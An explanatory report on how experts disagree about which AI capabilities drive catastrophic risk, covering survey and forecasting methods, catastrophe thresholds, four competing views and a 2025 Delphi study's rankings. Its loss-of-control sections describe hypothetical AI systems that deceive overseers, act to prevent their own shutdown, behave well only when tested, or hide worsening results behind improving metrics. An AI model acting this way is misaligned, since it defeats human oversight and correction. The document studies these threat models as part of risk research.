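# How much experts disagree about which AI capabilities drive catastrophic risk, and why

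## What experts are asked and how their disagreement is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe if, for example, people used it to write malicious software or build a biological weapon. An AI system could also act against the wishes of the people who run it and resist correction, which researchers call loss of control. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate their frequency, so governments and AI companies rely heavily on the judgment of experts: AI researchers, biologists, security specialists and people with good forecasting records.

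Some of these experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero, and others put it near certainty. They also disagree about which capabilities the danger comes from. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding software flaws or troubleshooting virology experiments. The first disagreement is about level and the second is about ranking. The two are easy to confuse, and a single probability of catastrophe does not distinguish them.

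### From capability to harm

A capability harms nobody by itself. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat it as only the source of a risk, and they quote a simple formula for the rest of the path, which Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025):

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

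The vertical bar means "given that". Murray and colleagues use a longer chain for cyberattacks: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) divides a biological attack into similar steps, from the number of people with the necessary skills to the number who might die. Loss of control requires no human with bad intentions, so for the middle link the expert has to judge whether a system would pursue aims its operators do not share, and whether anyone would stop it.

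So an expert who names cyber as the most dangerous capability has answered several questions at once. A virologist may be sure that an AI system can coach a novice through laboratory work and still rank biology low, because they think very few people want to start an epidemic. Small differences also multiply along the chain. If one expert's estimate is three times another's at each of three links, their final estimates differ by a factor of 27. If their differences run in opposite directions, they may reach the same number for incompatible reasons, and a table of final answers will show them as agreeing.

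### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is the one-off survey, in which many people answer a questionnaire once, without seeing anyone else's views. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers collected in late 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Random subsets of respondents received different versions of the question about extinction. One version concerned future AI advances in general, another concerned human inability to control advanced AI, and a third repeated the general wording but set a limit of 100 years. No respondent saw more than one version, so differences in the answers to each version are differences between groups of people and don't show anyone changing their mind.

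In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were roughly half domain experts and half superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in earlier tournaments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups of their own type, and then in mixed groups. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers gave them incentives to share their best arguments.

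Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, considered ordinary tournaments a poor fit for such questions, partly because feedback comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and scored better the closer they came. This method rewards knowing one's peers, but it is much less clear that it rewards being right about the end of the century. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, concedes that the evidence is limited.

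In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, an expert distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. Experts rated only the risks within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, but all of them could choose their top three concerns from the full list of 24 risks. Repeated rounds can remove disagreement caused by misread definitions, but a typical three-round study takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

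In a conditional forecast, the expert assumes that something has happened and then gives a probability. Researchers can include this type of question in any of the other study formats. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) had passed particular tests by early 2026. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a standing panel of experts and superforecasters gave separate answers for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress.

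The conditional question is useful because it isolates part of the chain. Suppose one expert is certain that a capability will arrive and sees a 1% chance of catastrophe once it does. Another gives the capability a 10% chance of arriving and sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and none otherwise. Both report a 1% risk overall, but their estimates differ tenfold when they are asked to assume the capability. These estimates can include more than the effect of the capability itself. An expert told to assume that AI matches top virologists may reasonably infer that AI has advanced in other ways too, and raise the estimate for that reason.

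### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

Each study also sets a catastrophic threshold, the level of harm that an event must reach to count. The main ones differ enormously.

| Threshold | Horizon | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date, or the next 100 years | Grace and colleagues |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | 2022 tournament, in Hadshar |
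| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | 2022 tournament, in Hadshar; 2026 panel, Forecasting Research Institute |
| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale | Five years, to 2030 | Saeri and colleagues |
| More than 100,000 deaths in a human-caused epidemic | One year, 2028 | Biorisk study, Forecasting Research Institute |
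| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | 2026 panel, Forecasting Research Institute |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe requires about 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi study's. Saeri and colleagues give this as a reason their figures are hard to compare with the tournament's forecasts.

The Delphi threshold also combines two unequal harms, since either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion meets it. Righetti treats 12,000 expected deaths as roughly equivalent to $100 billion, which makes a million deaths more than 80 times as bad as the financial loss. An expert who thinks mainly about money is therefore judging the chance of a much less severe outcome than one who thinks about deaths. The 2026 panel paired $100 billion with only 50 deaths, so at Righetti's rate its death threshold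 is the less severe of the two.

The rows are also not ordered by severity. Permanent disempowerment could in principle happen without mass death, which would satisfy the first row but not the third. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that definitions of this kind exist because analysts worry at least as much about outcomes that would be similarly bad without extinction. The rows differ in cause as well, since the epidemic in the biorisk study need not involve AI, whereas the tournament questions in the table concern harm from AI.

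The time horizon matters just as much. A constant risk of 1% a year amounts to about 5% over five years and 53% over 75 years. The risk from a changing technology will not stay constant, so converting an annual figure for 2028 into one for the century requires assumptions about how the risk will change.

### Measuring how far apart the answers are

Suppose seven experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The 25th percentile, below which about a quarter of the answers fall, is 0.5%, and the 75th is 10% (conventions for small groups differ slightly). The interquartile range is the distance between them, 9.5 percentage points, and it covers the middle half of the answers.

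The standard deviation uses every answer. It measures the typical distance from the mean, squaring each distance so that large ones count more. In this group it is about 22 points. If the most worried expert changed their answer from 60% to 20%, the standard deviation would fall to about 7 points, while the interquartile range would stay the same. A large standard deviation may therefore reflect broad disagreement or one expert whose answer is far from the rest.

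Both measures are in percentage points, which can hide large relative differences between small probabilities. A group whose quartiles are 0.01% and 1% has an interquartile range of just under one point and looks almost unanimous, even though the upper quartile is 100 times the lower. The ratio between the quartiles shows this difference and is usually more informative for rare catastrophes, although it cannot be calculated when the lower quartile is zero. Grace and colleagues report the interquartile range for their extinction questions as a single width, from which readers cannot calculate the ratio.

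These measures of disagreement differ from a confidence interval, which describes how precisely a study has estimated the group's mean or median. Confidence intervals shrink as more people take part, even if those people disagree as much as before. The bars on the biorisk study's main chart are confidence intervals. Grace and colleagues point out that one of their intervals narrowed between surveys because the sample grew, though respondents' views had not converged.

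Disagreement between experts also differs from each expert's own uncertainty. In one hypothetical Delphi panel, every expert puts 20 of the 100 points on catastrophe. In another, a fifth of the experts put all 100 points there and the rest put none. The average is 20 points in both, so a chart of pooled answers would show the same bar. But the experts in the first panel agree that they are unsure, while those in the second are sure and contradict one another. Agreement alongside uncertainty also occurs in practice. The experts and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's estimates produced medians close to the original ones, though all of them expressed great uncertainty. More discussion might help the second panel, but it would do little for people who already agree, who need better evidence.

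### Level and ranking

This illustration uses three invented experts and three sources of catastrophe. Adding the figures assumes that the catastrophes never coincide, which is good enough here.

| Expert | Cyber | Biology | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 5% | 1% | 16% |
| Y | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Z | 1% | 5% | 10% | 16% |

X's and Y's estimates differ a hundredfold on every item, so in a survey of overall risk one would look like an alarmist and the other like a sceptic. But both attribute about 62% of the total risk to cyber, 31% to biology and 6% to loss of control. Z gives the same total as X but ranks the three sources in the reverse order. A survey of overall risk alone would show X and Z in agreement, even though they disagree about which source contributes most.

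Rank correlation expresses this as a number. When there are no ties, the most common form, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. Identical orders give +1 and opposite orders give −1. X and Y score +1. For X and Z, the differences are 2, 0 and 2, so the squares add up to 8 and the result is −1. Three items have only six possible orders, so two people who ranked them at random would match perfectly one time in six, and longer lists give a better test because chance matches are rarer.

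Longer lists are also harder to rank. Saeri and colleagues found in pilot tests that ordering risks beyond the top few felt artificial to experts, so they asked for up to three unranked choices and reported the share of experts naming each risk. The baseline is 12.5%, the share each risk would get if experts picked three of the 24 at random. The results depend a lot on how the researchers define the categories. One category, weapons and cyberattacks, covers both malware and biological weapons, so readers can't tell from a vote for it which of the two an expert fears more. It also overlaps with another category, dangerous capabilities. Nor can readers tell whether an expert chose a "top concern" because it seemed likely or because it would be terrible, an ambiguity that Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their own questions about concern.

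Ranking matters most to anyone deciding which capabilities to test first. With one team of testers and a choice of three subjects, X and Y would both start with cyber and Z with loss of control if they went by size of risk alone. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters likewise disagreed widely about the probability of extinction from AI, yet both groups gave AI the largest share of an imaginary extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. Relative weights also show how much larger one risk is than another. An expert who gave 6%, 5% and 4% would rank the three sources as X does but would have much less reason to put most of the effort into cyber.

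Murray and colleagues would direct new evaluations to the steps in the chain leading to harm where uncertainty is greatest and a result would have the most effect. These are not always found in the area of biggest risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of a cyberattack that stalls because the attackers cannot navigate large codebases without AI. That skill then deserves its own test, but a ranking of "cyber" against "biology" would not show this.

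Level matters again when someone has to decide what a test result means. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies first state how much risk is too much, then use that limit to help set capability thresholds, the test results at which extra safety measures begin. Even if X and Y agreed to run the same cyber test on the same day and accepted the same limit on risk, X would want the safety measures to begin at a much lower score.

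## Four views of which capabilities matter most

Experts who disagree about which capabilities to test first usually have different catastrophes in mind. Some worry most about AI systems that can act alone, deceive the people in charge of them and take over AI research. Others put biological and cyber skills first, because these help people who already want to do harm. A third group points to persuasion, surveillance and the replacement of human labour, which could concentrate power or weaken institutions without a single dramatic event. Sceptics answer that no capability is the limiting factor, because the need for physical work, slow adoption and human defences all make it hard to turn a capability into a catastrophe.

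These positions overlap. For example, *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, covers loss of control, authoritarian surveillance of whole populations, and AI that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them.

### Systems that resist correction

People normally deal with a faulty machine by switching it off or changing it. This fails if the machine can foresee the attempt and prevent it, which would take several capabilities at once. Autonomy lets a system work through long tasks without a person approving each step. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes deception as misrepresenting information for some advantage, so that a model's output does not match what its internal representations suggest. Testers would probably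 catch a deceptive system that could not tell a test from real use, and a system that recognised every test but had little autonomy could do little to stop people from switching it off or changing it.

Hadshar reports that some participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament argued that an AI system might have an incentive to act to prevent its own shutdown before anyone attempted one. Others thought a system might pursue its reward so hard that it used up resources people need to live. Neither scenario requires the system to be malicious.

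Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* summarises AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's version of the argument. In his account, training selects systems that appear to do what their developers want. A system with other aims would also appear to, because doing so is the best way to stay in use and gain control of resources. Such systems could cooperate for years, until some unusual event weakened human control and many of them stopped cooperating at the same time.

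The most pessimistic writers add a rapid gain in ability. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) critically reassesses the scenario *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. In both, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI repeatedly improves AI, leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with human ones. A reader who rejects any one step can reject the conclusion, though the other steps may still be worth worrying about.

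Someone who holds this view would first measure how long a system can work unsupervised, especially on AI research, and whether it behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. Evidence against the view is hard to collect. It would count against the view if capable systems had real chances to disable their monitoring and left it alone, but only if they could not tell that they were being tested. If they could tell, they would behave just as well if Christiano's argument were correct.

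### Automated AI research as a multiplier

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The usual reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify all the other risks. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models."

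The interviewers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through recommendations and professional contacts, so the sample was not random. Participants in sixteen interviews also raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Many of these researchers therefore ranked the risk near the top without being convinced that its most dramatic version would happen.

A capability that multiplies others is hard to rank. Two experts may both expect automated research to lead to an engineered virus that causes the deaths, yet one may rank automated research first and the other biology. A survey would record this as a disagreement about rankings, though the experts differ only about which step to name.

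*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two ways that automating AI research could raise the danger. First, as AI systems do more of the research, people understand and check less of it, so they have fewer chances to notice a system with unwanted aims. Second, faster progress leaves companies, governments and the public less time to respond to each new capability, including those useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

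How much faster progress would become depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of the total research done so far doubles the efficiency of AI software *r* times, and that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling efficiency also doubles the research done per month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. If *r* is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last and progress keeps accelerating, but if *r* is one half, each takes twice as long and progress slows.

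Forethought, a research organisation, concludes from its own model that the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. If so, the first systems to automate AI development fully could produce far more advanced ones within months, even without extra computing power. Limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. Forethought considers both obstacles surmountable, partly because better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training in the past.

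Some of the automation has already happened. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up the training code for a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

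Anthropic says the remaining gap between models and human researchers is in judgement, such as choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. It took 129 moments from real work when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models to suggest a better next step. The best model's suggestion beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly, and another Claude model did the judging, the figures are better evidence that the models are improving than that they have overtaken researchers.

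Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They gave AI agents open-ended AI research projects, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with few moments of inspiration. The dispute is therefore partly about how much judgement AI research needs, and a higher score on a coding test would not resolve it. Toner and colleagues expected this difficulty. The workshop participants with strong views fell into two groups with different assumptions about how AI research works, so each group could interpret new data to fit its own assumptions.

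Some observations would count against the multiplier. Anthropic describes a future, which it thinks unlikely, in which the steep curves flatten because more computing power and data do not produce good judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Many of Field's interviewees named milestones that would change their minds, most often in coding. They mentioned the length of task an AI agent can finish alone, and one suggested waiting for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive.

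Forecasts of the speed-up are scarce. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. For example, doubling computing power and halving the amount that algorithms need gives a fourfold gain. METR asked whether some two-year period before 2029 would see as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

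The participants then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. That assumption removed most of the gap, but the groups still disagreed about what would follow. METR had also asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of Covid-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%, and assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The experts generally took such acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst. The medians are fragile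 because there were only 18 participants, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude, but the pattern suggests that the groups disagree more about whether faster research would lead to harm than about whether research will speed up.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents results from Wave 4 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, conducted in November and December 2025. The institute designed the wave around the idea that AI-driven research could set off an explosion in capabilities, but the forecasts it highlights concern indirect signs of this. The median expert expected the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the results. A reader noted in a comment on the post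 that this was five problems out of 15, so the measure is coarse, but the experts had still expected that score years later than it came. Their low forecasts for coding are therefore weak evidence that research automation will be slow.

The panel expected large investment in the meantime. The median expert forecast 92 gigawatts of capacity in the largest data centres by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The median forecast for the leading AI companies' value per employee was $20 million by 2030, up from $14.2 million in late 2025. Forecasters gave incompatible reasons for such numbers. Some saw a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff. Similar forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how many panellists expect AI to speed up its own development.

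### Skills that help people attack

The case for putting biology and cyber first rests on what Grey and Segerie call misuse, where the harm comes from the person using the AI system. The system may work exactly as its makers intended, so the case does not depend on AI systems having harmful goals. Grey and Segerie argue that one motivated person with AI could do what used to require a team of experts and large resources.

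This could matter a great deal, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that 8,000 people in the world would start a deadly epidemic if they could, and that one person in 100,000 has the necessary skill. If motive and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.08. If AI raised the share of people with the skill to one in 1,000, the expected number would rise to eight, even if nobody became more malicious and no AI system disobeyed anyone.

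The danger could also arrive early, because a model only has to be good enough at a particular task to pose it. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. It is reassuring that defenders found these flaws first, but Anthropic reports that repairing them has become the bottleneck.

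The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI is affecting jobs slowly, as earlier technologies did, but he is much more worried about cyber and biological risk. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, who respond to him in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, he argues that AI models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers didn't foresee. He therefore considers experience with earlier technologies a poor guide and thinks governments may have to keep some products off the market.

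Cybercrime is already costly, but its losses come from many separate crimes, not a single catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected annual losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many respondents thought deception through faked video and personalised messages would drive the increase. People who hold this view are thinking of something more like an epidemic or an attack that disables essential infrastructure when they talk about a catastrophe.

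On this view, the first thing to measure is uplift, the extra success people have at a task because they can use AI. An experiment can give some novices an AI model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how many complete a safe stand-in for the dangerous work. The argument would be weaker if the AI group did no better, or did better on written tasks but failed in the lab. In cybersecurity, it would also be weaker if defenders gained as much from the same models as attackers did and successful attacks became no more common or damaging.

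### Gradual loss of power

Some catastrophes might have no perpetrator. Grey and Segerie describe "systemic" risks, which come from how AI fits into an economy and a political system, even when no single AI system misbehaves. AI-generated material could make truth harder to distinguish from fiction. Automation could leave many people without economic importance, and people who rely on AI to think for them could lose the ability to think without it. A few companies or governments could end up controlling the best systems.

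The ability to automate labour belongs on this list for political as well as economic reasons. A ruler who needs clerks, police officers and taxpayers has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI did their work, the ruler would depend less on their cooperation. *When AI builds itself* describes organisations of 100 people that could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. It warns that the same efficiency could be used for mass surveillance, or for influence operations that tailor manipulation to each individual.

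Secrecy could add to the imbalance. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to reserve models capable of AI research for their own use. Interviewees raised concentration of power as a concern in six of the 25 interviews. A former employee of a leading AI company feared that the first group to automate research would gain permanent control over AI development.

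Christiano has also described a failure in which nobody seizes power. Organisations use AI to improve what they can measure, and the measures gradually stop reflecting what people care about. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a system told to cut the crime rate might make crimes harder to report and then hide the change, so the reported figures would keep improving while conditions got worse.

The 2026 panel gave a forecast for one of these outcomes. China and Russia are the two authoritarian states among the ten largest economies, and the median expert expected the number to stay at about two through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then. Forecasters who gave higher numbers argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

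Persuasion is probably the easiest of these capabilities to test, since researchers can compare how far an AI system and a human change people's beliefs. Next, they could track how much paid work AI does with little human help, though it is hard to tell whether AI is the cause when hiring changes. In Wave 4, the median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some forecasters blamed AI and others the wider economy. If AI spread widely while ordinary people kept their bargaining power and governments continued to lose elections, this view would look much weaker. Finding out would take years, and those who hold the view fear that some of the changes would be irreversible by then.

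### Obstacles between ability and catastrophe

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gave the sceptical position its best-known name in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, rather than a separate species, and they think this control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

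Their economic argument is that adoption takes time, because after a new capability appears, companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give the example of medicine, where clinical trials would still take years even if AI discovered drugs much faster. They want to make those trials more efficient, but they do not expect superintelligence to simply remove such constraints.

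Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption gives little protection against criminals, because an attacker, unlike a hospital or a bank, can use a new model without reorganising first. Their argument about misuse relies on defence instead. Automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders adopted them too and often had better access to the systems being tested. In biology, an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical know-how, so governments can intervene in other ways, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

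Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk during the transition. The internet's early years were also rough, with worms doing billions of dollars of damage and teenagers bringing down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer strengthening these targets to restricting AI models, partly because they think freely available models are at most a few months behind the best. But they concede that the US government has done little of this so far. Their argument therefore gives more reason to think that defences could hold than that they will.

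Two other sceptics, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, trace the idea of runaway superintelligence to 1990s science fiction and call its continuing influence a scandal in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Another, the computer scientist Cal Newport, thinks the danger comes from AI companies' reckless experiments in pursuit of superintelligence. He argues that companies could avoid these by following common-sense safety rules and concentrating on useful products. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies to Kapoor and Narayanan that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

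In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself. Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani therefore plan to test AI agents regularly on long, open-ended research, and to study how quickly organisations adopt AI. They give priority to nearly the same capability as people who fear loss of control, although they distrust most existing tests of it. A catastrophic attack that succeeded despite serious investment in defence would also count against the sceptics.

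### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One is whether capable systems develop goals of their own, including a drive to preserve themselves. In the tournament, some forecasters argued that AI would have no ill intent, that safety research would grow and that people would not hand over critical systems. Others said that people would hand them over because it was efficient, and that safety research was not keeping pace. Strong evidence of self-preservation would make a sceptic worry more about losing control of AI, and strong evidence against it would remove much of that worry. But evidence against it would barely reduce worries about attackers and concentrated power, because automated research would still speed up both dangers.

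People may lack the skill, materials or motive to carry out an attack, and experts disagree about which shortage matters most. In the earlier illustration, AI raised the expected number of capable attackers from 0.08 to eight. Suppose nine in ten of them cannot obtain the materials, with or without AI. Both figures fall tenfold, to 0.008 and 0.8, but AI still multiplies the risk by 100. If only eight people in the world had the motive, the original figures would fall to 0.00008 and 0.008. Sceptics may therefore be right that other obstacles keep the risk low, but this doesn't show that AI's contribution is small. To show that, they would need evidence that AI does not supply the missing skill, or that nearly everyone who gains it fails at the next step.

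Views also differ on how quickly institutions can adapt. The fear that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it came up in 17 of Field's 25 interviews. Optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress increases risk by leaving less time to respond, but they disagreed on whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a disaster could kill 10% of humanity. Researchers could gather useful evidence on this question by measuring how quickly systems are repaired after a serious cyberattack, or how quickly new laws follow a near miss, without knowing what future models will be able to do.

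Studies set different thresholds for catastrophe, and the choice of threshold can determine how they rank capabilities before they consider any arguments about AI. Surveillance and persuasion could rank low in a study that counts deaths within five years but high in one that counts a totalitarian regime nobody can remove, which Grey and Segerie class as an existential risk.

How much experts appear to disagree can also depend on the time horizon. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say it is hard to find a middle ground between their position and that of *AI 2027*. Yet in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and several co-authors (2025) find considerable agreement about the near term. Both sides expect AI to function mostly as an ordinary tool until strong AGI arrives, and to remain unsuitable through at least 2029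 for tasks that demand very high reliability. Someone who expects automated research to transform AI in the 2030s could therefore give nearly the same risk estimate as a sceptic for 2028 but a very different one for 2050.

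## How experts rank the risks when asked to compare them

Measuring how many experts hold each of the four views requires asking a large group about the same list of risks. Saeri and colleagues did this with 24 AI risks in their Delphi study, which teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025 and published in June 2026. Five risks ranked almost equally, and none of the 24 was a top-three concern for as many as three in ten experts.

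### The panel and the questions

The organisers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people they invited this way, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. Every participant needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than experts in general do.

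The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities. Only nine worked for companies that build the most advanced AI models, too few to show whether their staff rank the risks differently.

Experts gave their first ratings in September and could explain them in writing. The October and November forms were pre-filled with each person's previous answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. In all, 214 experts completed the three rounds.

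MIT FutureTech's study asked experts, for each risk, "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030, assuming business as usual. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion, and anything above a million deaths or $100 billion was catastrophic. The scale covered ten kinds of harm in all, including damage to infrastructure, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Experts who expected a risk to cause several kinds of harm had to use the highest level that any kind reached, so a risk could count as catastrophic for its effect on privacy alone.

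To get a single score, the researchers numbered the levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and weighted each number by the share of points it received. An expert who put 50 points on substantial harm and 50 on severe harm would give a score of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. An expert who put 20 points on minor harm, 35 on substantial, 20 on severe and 25 on catastrophic would also give 3.5, although the second expert sees a one in four chance of catastrophe and the first sees none. Ranking risks by average severity can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the probability of catastrophe.

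### Five risks almost level

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals for the group's average probability of catastrophe.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
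| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only what AI systems get wrong or spread inadvertently, since deliberate disinformation has its own category.

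The top five risks by mean severity differ by only 0.05 points. The probabilities of catastrophe differ more, and ranking by them changes the order. Misaligned AI (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) both rank above false information by probability of catastrophe, though neither is in the top five by mean severity. MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an online tool for exploring the data, sorts the risks by probability of catastrophe unless the reader switches to mean severity, so two people using it can see different rankings.

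The intervals are too wide to settle the order of the first four risks. Dangerous capabilities leads weapons and cyberattacks by half a percentage point, while each interval is roughly ten points wide. Even its 4.9-point lead over competitive dynamics is too small to rule out chance. The interval widths imply a standard error of about 2.4 points for each estimate and about 3.4 for the difference, so the lead is only 1.4 standard errors, and the usual test requires about two. Its lead over false information is 8.7 points, or 2.6 standard errors, and is probably real even though those two intervals overlap slightly. These calculations are rough because they treat the two groups of raters in each comparison as separate, although some people belonged to both.

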